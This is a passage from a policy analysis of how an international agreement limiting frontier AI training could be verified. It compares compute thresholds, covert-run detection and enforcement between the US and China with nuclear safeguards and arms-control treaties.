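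One layer can also make another more effective. A whistleblower can tell inspectors which building to search, and inconsistent records can show them whom to interview. The 50% figures are only illustrative, and a government might learn more by hiring a team to hide a training run from its own inspectors than by refining the calculation. Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial testing, along with pilot programmes.

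### Evidence that computing does not leave

Some of the IAEA's methods would need little change. Inspectors can count chips, seal cabinets, install cameras and compare sales records with deliveries. They could visit data centres at short notice, although companies and armed forces would worry about what else the inspectors might see.

Environmental sampling, which exposed undeclared nuclear work in North Korea and Iran, has no natural equivalent for AI training, and this may be the biggest loss in applying nuclear verification to AI. A chip looks the same after a training run as it did before. Its owner can delete the files and rent the chip to customers the next day, so inspectors who arrive a week later may find no sign of the run.

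Records kept by the chips could replace samples. But IAEA inspectors collect their samples themselves, while a chip's records depend on hardware and software that the inspected state or its suppliers may have altered. Much of the research Baker and colleagues call for is therefore about security, including ways to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design.

Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage because some materials are suspicious in themselves. Ordinary power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 90%, so a state that makes it has to explain why. AI chips aren't suspicious in this way because the same chips can be used for both training and inference. A rule restricting some chips to inference, enforced by hardware that can't train efficiently, would restore some of that advantage but limit what owners could do with the chips.

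These losses make early detection more important for AI than for nuclear material. If inspectors can't reconstruct a training run after it ends, they can't rely on late discovery to deter the next one. A whistleblower or a copy of the model might still expose the violation, but there would be much less physical evidence.

### Accepting that some chips will stay hidden

If inspectors can't find every chip, an agreement might still work if the hidden ones are too few to matter. The most detailed attempt to design such an agreement is Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecast AI 2027. The project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Plan A calls for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July.

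*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how verification would work. The United States and China would control chip production together, trace existing chips and move them into data centres that both could audit. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead investigators to many of the rest. He reports that investigators could find 98.5% of all chips. A state that trained a military AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

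The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States also carries out its part well. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5% is slightly above that range. The supplement's median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. The scenario uses about 500,000, out of a world stock of 200 million at the start of 2029.

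This would be a serious failure by the standard of a first bomb. Half a million H100-equivalents equal five significant quantities and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a week. The range of 0.1% to 1.4% equals 2 to 28 significant quantities.

The AI Futures Project finds the risk tolerable because it compares the hidden chips with the open ones. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, or 200 times as many as in the covert project. Superpower arms control relies on the same kind of comparison, whereas IAEA inspectors look for 8 kg of plutonium regardless of how many tonnes other countries have.

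The comparison is less reassuring if the open projects have to stop. In Plan A, the two governments raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities and then hold it for years at about the level of the most able humans. During that time, a covert project would need only to pass the ceiling, not to outpace the open projects' 100 million chips. The advantage of those chips would depend on how quickly their owners could resume work after discovering the violation. The covert project's speed would also depend on how many research ideas reached it from outside.

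Recent smuggling gives mixed evidence about the 1.4% upper figure. Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China by 2025 is 3%, more than twice as high. But not all smuggled chips would stay hidden after a deal, and 660,000 chips would be only 0.3% of a stock of 200 million. The 1.4% figure would hold only if governments tracked chips made from now on much better than they have tracked those sold so far.

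In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the AI 2040 plan is feasible. He points out that it requires declarations and monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, while the project acknowledges in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist. He also rejects the claim that the system would work without trust, because the parties would have to trust the opening declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

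People disagree about hidden chips largely because they assume different equivalents of conversion time. If the aim is to prevent a single training run of 10^26 FLOP, the world would have 33 days to respond to 100,000 hidden chips. If the aim is to prevent one country from gaining a decisive advantage over every other, the AI Futures Project thinks the world would have more than ten years, even with several times as many chips hidden. An inspection system that is too slow for the first aim might be good enough for the second.

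## Whether AI has anything like a first bomb

The IAEA tries to stop every bomb, which makes sense because a country's first bomb changes a great deal. An agreement that tries to stop every training run above 10^26 FLOP makes sense only if finishing one such run does too. But a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP may be hardly better than one trained with 0.9 × 10^26, and its owner may gain no more than a nuclear power gains from an extra warhead.

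### Capability grows by degrees

If AI improves gradually, a covert training run advances a state's capabilities somewhat while its rivals are also advancing, and the state never goes suddenly from having nothing to having a weapon. The state would then gain little by cheating, so modest, fairly slow verification would be enough to deter it.

Measurements of AI progress mostly support this objection. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 167 in September 2026. Progress sped up during 2024, but since then the best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year. At that rate, a covert model that beat the best known one by five points would put its owner about four months ahead, which is a useful lead but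 not much like going from no bombs to one.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in half its attempts, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the length doubles roughly every four months. This growth is very fast, but each model still extends what the last one could do.

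Neither measurement can rule out a sudden change. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring of 2026, scored at least 16 hours. A jump beyond that would not show up. The index averages many abilities, so it can rise smoothly while one ability goes from useless to dependable within a few months.

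### Where a state becomes a nuclear power

The nuclear side of the comparison is also unclear, because states get to the bomb gradually and people disagree about when they have arrived. *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (Hymans, 2010) compares two criteria. The older one is a state's first nuclear test. The NPT uses this criterion, counting as nuclear powers only states that had built and exploded a device before 1967. The newer one, which officials and analysts have increasingly used since the 1990s, is the moment a state has a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. That threshold is partly a convention, because the IAEA chose the amount.

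The two tests give different answers for several countries. Israel has probably had usable weapons since 1973, and perhaps since 1967, but has apparently never tested one. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

North Korea is the most awkward case. The CIA told Congress in 2002 that the country had had one or two weapons since the early 1990s. Documents North Korea handed over in 2008 reportedly showed that it had too little plutonium for a bomb in the early 1990s. Its first test, in 2006, released less than a kiloton, and Hymans concluded that North Korea still wasn't a nuclear weapon state. Yet prominent analysts in Washington thought its supposed bombs helped explain why the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 rather than North Korea. If they were right, North Korea had some of the protection of a first bomb before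 it had a working one.

In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Levite and Dalton (2026) place states on a scale by how long they would need to get a weapon. They stress that all the times are rough estimates.

| Stage | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical ability from a civilian industry | Over two years |
| Hedging | A deliberate option that it can still reverse | Over six months |
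| Threshold | The means to make the material and the device | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate parts for a crude first weapon | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosives stored apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

No single day stood out as Iran moved up this scale. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared it a "nuclear state" as early as February 2010, after its scientists learned to enrich uranium to 20%, according to *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026). The IAEA estimates that about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further. Based on figures in Fortune (2025), Iran had enough for about six and a half bombs in February 2025 and nearly ten in May. But the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, according to Kayhan Life's *Checking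 Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says*.

Governments therefore had to choose where to draw a line. Hymans and Gratias (2013) contrast President Obama's red line, an Iranian weapon, with Prime Minister Netanyahu's, the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's position assumed that a significant quantity is equivalent to a bomb. AI negotiators would have the same disagreement about where to draw a line in a gradual process.

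The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whom Hymans quotes but disagrees with, gave the best reason for choosing the earlier line. He argued that a government that could have a usable bomb within days or hours already has one for practical purposes, because nobody else would have time to react.

Hymans thinks this goes too far. He accepts that the line between nuclear and non-nuclear states may be a social construction, but denies that anyone can redraw it at will. He argues that getting even a small arsenal is a revolutionary step, and that an explosion of several kilotons is hard to dispute. Estimates of hidden plutonium, in his view, rely heavily on guesswork and are open to political abuse. He also worries that an earlier line would make it easier to count as a nuclear state. Japan, which already has the plutonium, might accept the label without deciding to build a bomb.

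Events since then have given him some support. Iran's stockpile of enough material for ten bombs did not prevent the attacks of June 2025 or the war that began in February 2026, and may have helped cause them. *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (Brewer, 2026) finds the research divided on whether being close to a bomb brings a state more benefit or more risk. There is hardly any such disagreement about having a bomb, the stage on the scale that matters much more than the rest.

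Nuclear history therefore resolves part of the objection, because it shows that governments can set a strict detection goal for a gradual process by choosing a stage early enough that they can still respond. But it doesn't show that AI has any stage as important as the first bomb.

### Gradual growth with sudden effects

A small improvement can matter a great deal if it makes a model good enough for a task for the first time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then improved sharply once training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics of such examples reply that the jump comes from the scoring, because a test that marks answers only as right or wrong will show a jump even if the model's answers have been getting steadily closer. This is a good point about measurement, but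 users often have no use for a close answer, just as a hacker has little use for a tool that gets through nine of a network's ten defences and fails to break in.

Hacking is also the clearest recent example of a model reaching a new level. OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous they could be, and "Critical" is the top level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cyber capabilities. The first model it treated as "High", the level below, had come out seven months earlier. Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was roughly in line with the existing trend, so an ordinary amount of progress was enough to reach the Critical level.

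But OpenAI drew this line itself, and two days later it began releasing the model to customers, while limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. No government would treat its first bomb that way. A state that secretly had such a model could break into more networks until its rivals fixed the flaws or built a similar model. That would be a serious but probably temporary advantage.

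The automation of AI research is a better candidate for a first bomb, because each advance could speed up the next. A simple formula shows how a gradual change could have a sudden effect here. Suppose that AI systems take over a share s of the work of research and do it in no time at all, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

| Share of the work automated | Speed of research |
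|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The first half of the work only doubles the speed. The step from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people supervised the work. The 35% gain in the table is an upper limit because it assumes that the work Claude led took no time. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. This is consistent with the formula, under which a doubling requires a share of at least 50%.

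This finding is therefore good evidence that an abrupt change hasn't happened yet, but weak evidence about whether one will. If the share kept growing at the same rate, the speed would still look unremarkable for some time and then rise steeply.

A stronger reason for doubt is that research depends on experiments, which need chips. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run. Even if AI systems did everything else instantly, research would only go twice as fast. They might design better experiments and so need fewer, but nobody knows how many fewer. A covert project would be limited more, because it would have a small fraction of the world's chips and spend more of its time waiting.

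So AI development could reach a point comparable to a first bomb, but nobody can say what level of training would reach it. A treaty therefore could not set its limit just below that point, as the IAEA tries to do with the amount of metal needed for a bomb. Even if negotiators guessed the level correctly, their limit would soon be out of date.

### How a compute limit ages

Eight kilograms of plutonium will make no more bombs in ten years than today, but the capability a developer can get from 10^26 FLOP grows every year as researchers find better training methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months, so the computation needed for a fixed capability falls about 2.5-fold a year. The next table compares this with falls of 3-fold and 6-fold a year. It starts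 from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the agreement begins, and the last column uses the earlier estimate that 100,000 H100s could finish such a run in 33 days.

| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | After three years | H100s needed to finish in 33 days, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 16,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 11,000 |
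| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 2,800 |

After two years, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow anyone to train a model it was meant to prevent, using six to 36 times less computation than the limit permits. Daley points out that this problem differs from a hidden data centre because nobody has broken the rules. The agreement would fail even if inspectors did their job perfectly.

Hiding becomes easier for those who do cheat. If the computation needed falls 3-fold a year, the chips for a 33-day run draw about 70 megawatts at the start and 8 megawatts two years later. The significant quantity of chips shrinks at the same rate, so inspectors who at first had to notice 100,000 missing chips would by then have to notice 11,000.

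An agreement might slow this decline. Researchers develop many new methods by running large experiments, and a limit on training would prevent some of those experiments. This is one reason the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training. But ideas are even harder to inspect than chips, because a paper on a more efficient algorithm looks much like any other paper.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by training it further on examples of a particular task, rewarding good answers, or teaching it to use tools such as a web browser. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. The methods usually take about 1% of the computation of the main run, and the largest share they found, apart from a small robotics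 model, was 14%. A state could therefore stop just short of 10^26 FLOP and, if new methods of this kind had appeared since the treaty was signed, end up with a model equivalent to one trained with several times the limit.

The European Union's AI Act counts all the computation that goes into improving a model before its release. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only the main training run. They argue that the known relationship between computation and performance applies to that run, that later training adds little to the total, and that regulators can't measure again each time somebody adjusts the model. This seems sensible for a regulator deciding which companies to look at, but it is riskier for a treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat would move as much of its training as possible into the uncounted part. The argument also depends on later training remaining a small share of the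 total.

Even a complete count of training would miss some gains in capability. Daley notes that some models perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, so a developer can add capabilities without new training.

### Fixed, moving and capability thresholds

Baker suggests updating a compute threshold so that it keeps covering high-risk development as algorithms improve. A treaty could do this on a schedule. If negotiators assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would drop to about 10^24 after just over four years, which is where the draft by Scher and colleagues begins. Starting there allows for roughly four years of algorithmic progress in advance, or two and a half years if the fall is 6-fold, but it also bans many runs that are harmless today.

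Heim and Koessler warn that the threshold may sometimes need to rise. Regulators may learn that models above it are less dangerous than they feared, or society may get better at defending itself. Cheaper computing would also bring a growing number of small developers under the rules, making oversight more costly for everyone. Each revision could reopen the argument between rival governments about how dangerous AI is.

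Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed fixed computing thresholds if the growth in computing continued. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The forecasts extend patterns in models released between 2017 and 2023 and exclude unreleased models. If an agreement required states to declare large training runs without banning them, inspectors might have to check dozens of runs instead of two, and a false declaration would be easier to overlook.

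A threshold set relative to the largest run so far avoids this problem. Kumar and Manning expect a stable 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grows, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. More and more people could then train models as capable as earlier frontier models without crossing it. That is acceptable if the danger comes from being ahead, but the threshold is useless if the danger comes from a specific capability, such as attacking power grids. It also works badly against covert runs, because a state that secretly trained the largest model in the world would raise the threshold without others knowing.

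The third option is to limit what models can do, and OpenAI's "Critical" level is an example. This comes closest to what governments care about. But testers need the model, so somebody has usually trained it already, and inspectors looking for a secret model would have nothing to test. Testers may also miss abilities that emerge only after further training or better prompting. OpenAI had full access to Astra, but it said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level and did not assign that level until 1 September.

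Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use computation as a first filter, because they can estimate it before training starts, and then test the models that exceed a threshold. Parties to a treaty could similarly test declared models to learn roughly how much computation now produces a dangerous capability, and lower the compute limit to match. Inspectors would still look for chips and training runs, which they have some hope of finding.

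### Measuring the lead in months

None of these thresholds determines how quickly inspectors need to find a covert training run. The nuclear scale suggests an answer because it is measured in time. Levite and Dalton's threshold state is three to six months from a device, and Wohlstetter's test was whether others would have time to react. For AI, the equivalent is the lead a violator could gain, or how long its rivals would need to catch up once its model was finished.

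This can be calculated, at least roughly. Let T be the length of the covert run in months, D the time from its start until the others discover it, and M the time they then need to train an equally good model. The violator's lead is

D + M − T

and there is no lead if the result is zero or less. Suppose that the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a state secretly trains a model with 10^27 on 100,000 H100s, which takes 11 months. When the others find out, they abandon the limit, spend two months preparing and train their own.

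| H100s the others can use | Time to match the model | Lead if they discover the run on its last day | Latest discovery that keeps the lead to three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 months | 3 months | Month 11 |
| 300,000 | 6 months | 6 months | Month 8 |
| 100,000 | 13 months | 13 months | Month 1 |

The violation and the goal of keeping the lead to three months are the same in every row, but inspectors have 11 months to find the run in one case and one month in another, because the other parties can respond faster in some cases. American officials could likewise treat Russian cheating under New START as harmless because the United States could respond quickly. An AI agreement that left its members with plenty of chips in monitored data centres could tolerate slower detection than one that destroyed them. Those same chips would make a sudden breakout easier, so the parties would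 have to weigh that risk against the risk of responding too slowly.

Discovering a training run shortly before it finished might be enough if the other parties could make the violator stop, though the violator would keep whatever it had trained so far. Even early discovery would not help much if they could neither stop the violator nor catch up.

If the goal is stated in months of lead, the parties don't have to identify a first bomb. They can treat a covert run as an increment, as the objection says it is, and decide how large an increment to accept. Such a goal is also easier to maintain as algorithms improve than a fixed number of FLOP, because the parties can recalculate each year what size of run would give a three-month lead. They can accept the looser standard of arms control if they think that lead is worth little, but they need something like safeguards if they think it could be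 decisive.

The calculation has the same weaknesses as estimates of how close a state is to a bomb. Levite and Dalton observe that such estimates depend heavily on the scenario and on who makes them. Insiders may underestimate the difficulties, and foreign experts may assume that others would work as carefully as their own country did decades ago. Analysts usually fall back on counting fissile material because it is the easiest part to measure, but this can be very misleading. AI analysts would be tempted to count chips for the same reason, although a state with a better algorithm could gain a longer lead with fewer chips. The uncertainty can also become enormous when inspectors lose access, as they have in Iran. Nobody relying on inspections can now say how many months Iran is from a bomb.

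A month's lead would also mean a larger gap in capability if automated research sped up progress. At the recent pace, a three-month lead is worth about three and a half points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If progress were five times faster, a violator would gain as much in about 18 days. The parties could allow for this by agreeing on the largest acceptable gap in capability and converting it to months using the pace of progress at the time. Inspectors would then have to find covert runs sooner as progress sped up.

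## Whether rules built for third countries can bind rivals of equal power

IAEA safeguards apply mainly to countries that had no nuclear weapons when the great powers drew up the NPT. An AI agreement would have to work differently, because it needs the consent of the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out a covert frontier training run. Neither government has to let inspectors in, no matter how quickly and reliably violations ought to be detected.

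### What other countries got for accepting safeguards

The NPT places much heavier obligations on some members than on others. The five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised not to transfer them. The other members accepted safeguards in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

Most governments had other reasons to agree. Many did not want a bomb or could not have built one, and cared more about keeping their neighbours from getting one. American nuclear weapons already protected West Germany, Japan and other American allies. When that was not enough, the United States applied pressure. In the mid-1970s, it warned South Korea that their alliance was at stake, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium.

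The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the nonproliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both were better off if few other states had the bomb, and they could press other countries much harder together than separately. In August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts of the Nonproliferation Treaty, while American troops were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam.

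Washington and Beijing could cooperate to keep other countries from training frontier models even if they trusted each other little, much as Washington and Moscow cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But that precedent doesn't explain how two rivals could restrain each other, since no stronger state could offer them protection or threaten to withdraw it.

The nuclear powers made one gesture towards equality. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets while their American competitors were exempt. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and all five nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary agreements. Each decides which plants to offer and can withdraw them, and the IAEA inspects only a few. So nuclear powers will tolerate international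 inspectors in civilian plants, but the agreements set no limits on weapons for those inspectors to verify.

### What rivals have accepted from each other

The earliest plan for strict nuclear control covered the great powers themselves. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity worldwide. American officials had concluded that inspectors could not reliably detect cheating by a government that ran its own plants, so they wanted to remove the plants from national control. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

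The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan's inspections, insisted on keeping its veto, and wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The plan's failure shows how hard it is to agree on strict controls when one rival has the weapon and the other expects to have it soon, since any order of steps favours one of them. It doesn't show that inspections alone were unacceptable, because Moscow had several objections.

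Argentina and Brazil accepted strict inspections from each other. Both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and both refused to join the NPT because they thought it discriminatory. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency (ABACC), in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and vice versa. They also accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. These controls were much the same as those they had rejected under the NPT, so they had objected largely to the treaty's unequal terms. However, neither country had a bomb to give up, and their rivalry had eased before the inspections began.

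The INF Treaty involved much more dangerous rivals, and its monitors stayed outside missile factories at Votkinsk in Russia and in Utah for 13 years. The Votkinsk factory was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could X-ray part of a sealed missile canister to check which one it held, without seeing everything inside. The treaty shows that superpowers will admit inspectors to a military site if the inspectors are checking something narrow and the terms are equal. But monitoring a factory gate works for missiles because they are too large to get out unnoticed, and it would not catch the product of a covert training run, which is a file.

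The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every member, including all five nuclear powers, and to private chemical companies. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and the United States finished last, in 2023. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another's territory, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

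No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The United States also limited its exposure with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad. The convention shows that great powers will accept equal rules for a weapon most of them no longer want, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for a technology they consider vital.

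Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. The reason is partly practical, since 190 countries inspecting each other would need arrangements between almost 18,000 pairs. A neutral institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Because the sample includes only signed treaties, it can't show how often a demand for inspections prevented an agreement.

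### What inspectors would learn

Agreeing to limit arms would save rival states money, yet they seldom do it. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is because inspectors need to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies attack it. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries.

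The fear of spying is reasonable. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on the UN's inspection teams in Iraq.

The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted activities share a building. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one obvious use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable trade secrets. Data centres fall between the two because they are as visible as silos, but the same chips can serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

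To check that a run stayed below a compute threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. From the answers, a rival could also learn how quickly the country could concentrate its computing power in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. The rival can store the data, so the inspected state has to worry about what better AI systems will extract from it in ten years.

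Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse. If China supplies less data about its chips because it fears revealing military programmes, American officials become less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in Washington cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes China more afraid of spying. Better analytical tools don't necessarily help, because they detect more violations from the same data but also reveal more secrets.

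To illustrate how this affects the choice of benchmark, suppose an agreement is worth 5 to each government before subtracting the harm from exposed secrets.

| What inspectors may see | Chance of detecting a covert run | Harm from exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers and power use | 30% | 1 |
| The same, plus data traffic between chips | 60% | 3 |
| The same, plus records of the work | 90% | 8 |

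If both governments accept a 60% chance of detection, they can agree, because the benefit of 5 exceeds the harm of 3. If they insist on 90%, the harm exceeds the benefit and they cannot agree. If better tools double what a rival can infer from each kind of data, even the 60% standard becomes unacceptable. The nonproliferation standard is therefore harder for rivals to negotiate than the arms control standard, even when it is the right one.

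But the belief that justifies the strict standard also makes an agreement more valuable. If both governments thought the other's covert run could be as serious as a first bomb, the agreement might be worth 10 to them, and they could accept a harm of 8. This holds only if both fear losing the race more than they hope to win it. A government confident of winning has little reason to sign at any standard, so the difficulty of inspecting it hardly matters.

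The other way to reach 90% is to reduce what inspectors learn beyond the answer they need. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. After months of dispute, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the material going in and out and the piping around the machines. The panels could hide the centrifuge design because the evidence inspectors needed was in the uranium.

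Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers this unproven across a whole agreement against a hostile government. He also wants joint tests of the methods before governments commit to negotiating positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system for nuclear tests. AI developers may pass any limit under discussion in far less time, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. He expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it.

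### Who could punish a rival

Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for nuclear violations because a great power could otherwise block its own punishment. The IAEA still refers serious violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If AI limits were enforced the same way, either country could block punishment for its own covert training run.

Weaker pressure has a poor record. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent on British territory, months after inspectors had certified the destruction of Russia's declared chemical stockpile. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats but did not request a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments don't make such requests when a great power backs the violator. They want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no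 government has to make the accusation. This would not force a great power to admit inspectors.

The main penalty for cheating a rival is usually that the rival stops complying too, as the INF Treaty shows. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The monitors outside the missile factory had left in 2001, so their success there has no bearing on this later violation. After five years of argument, the United States withdrew and was free to build such missiles itself.

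In the earlier calculation of gain and loss, this kind of response works mostly by reducing the gain. With a gain of 90 and a loss of 10, deterrence requires a 90% chance of timely detection. If the other side could match the violator quickly enough to cut the gain to 10, a 50% chance would be enough. A country can prepare such a response on its own, whereas punishment depends on other governments.

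Economic penalties could add to the loss. Daley suggests closer inspection at first, then suspending access to each other's markets. The United States could withhold chips, but it already withholds the best ones. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced China can buy under licence, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China builds up its own chip industry. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. A threat to cut off chips would therefore frighten China less than it would a country that depends on American supplies. An offer to lift the controls might still be attractive, much as access to civilian reactors was in 1968, but lifting them would also help China break out later.

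In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose sabotage in place of sanctions. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to bombing the data centre. They think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and want governments to make the threat clear enough to deter.

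Threatening to sabotage a rival's training run avoids the veto and needs no treaty. But a government cannot sabotage a run it hasn't found, and an attack comes too late if the developer has already copied the weights. Governments would therefore have to detect runs at least as quickly as under a treaty, without inspectors to help. The threat also gives them a reason to hide or bury their data centres. And because bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might start a war, that country's government may not believe the threat.

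### Denying chips instead of counting them

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. The paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation that has long been sceptical of arms control. It argues that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". Dodge and Hochberg think the competition depends on computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that inspectors can't usefully check any of these. They add in a note that Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument, from a conversation with one of them.

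This is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model. It is much weaker against a limit on training, which depends on how many chips a state has and how they are used over weeks or months. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and access to cloud computing. To do so, officials have to know where chips go, which is also the first step in counting them. They admit that current enforcement has gaps, and cite a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

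Their political objections are stronger. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also say China wants limits because it is behind. Each point is a reason for Washington to demand better verification. If only one side's courts would enforce a treaty, the other side's compliance would depend more on inspectors.

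Denial also has a time limit. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the allied hold over chip-making has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten. If so, the United States has more to offer China in a negotiation now than it will later. Denial also seems unlikely to prevent a dangerous training run in the United States, which is one of the two things an agreement is meant to do.

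### Four designs

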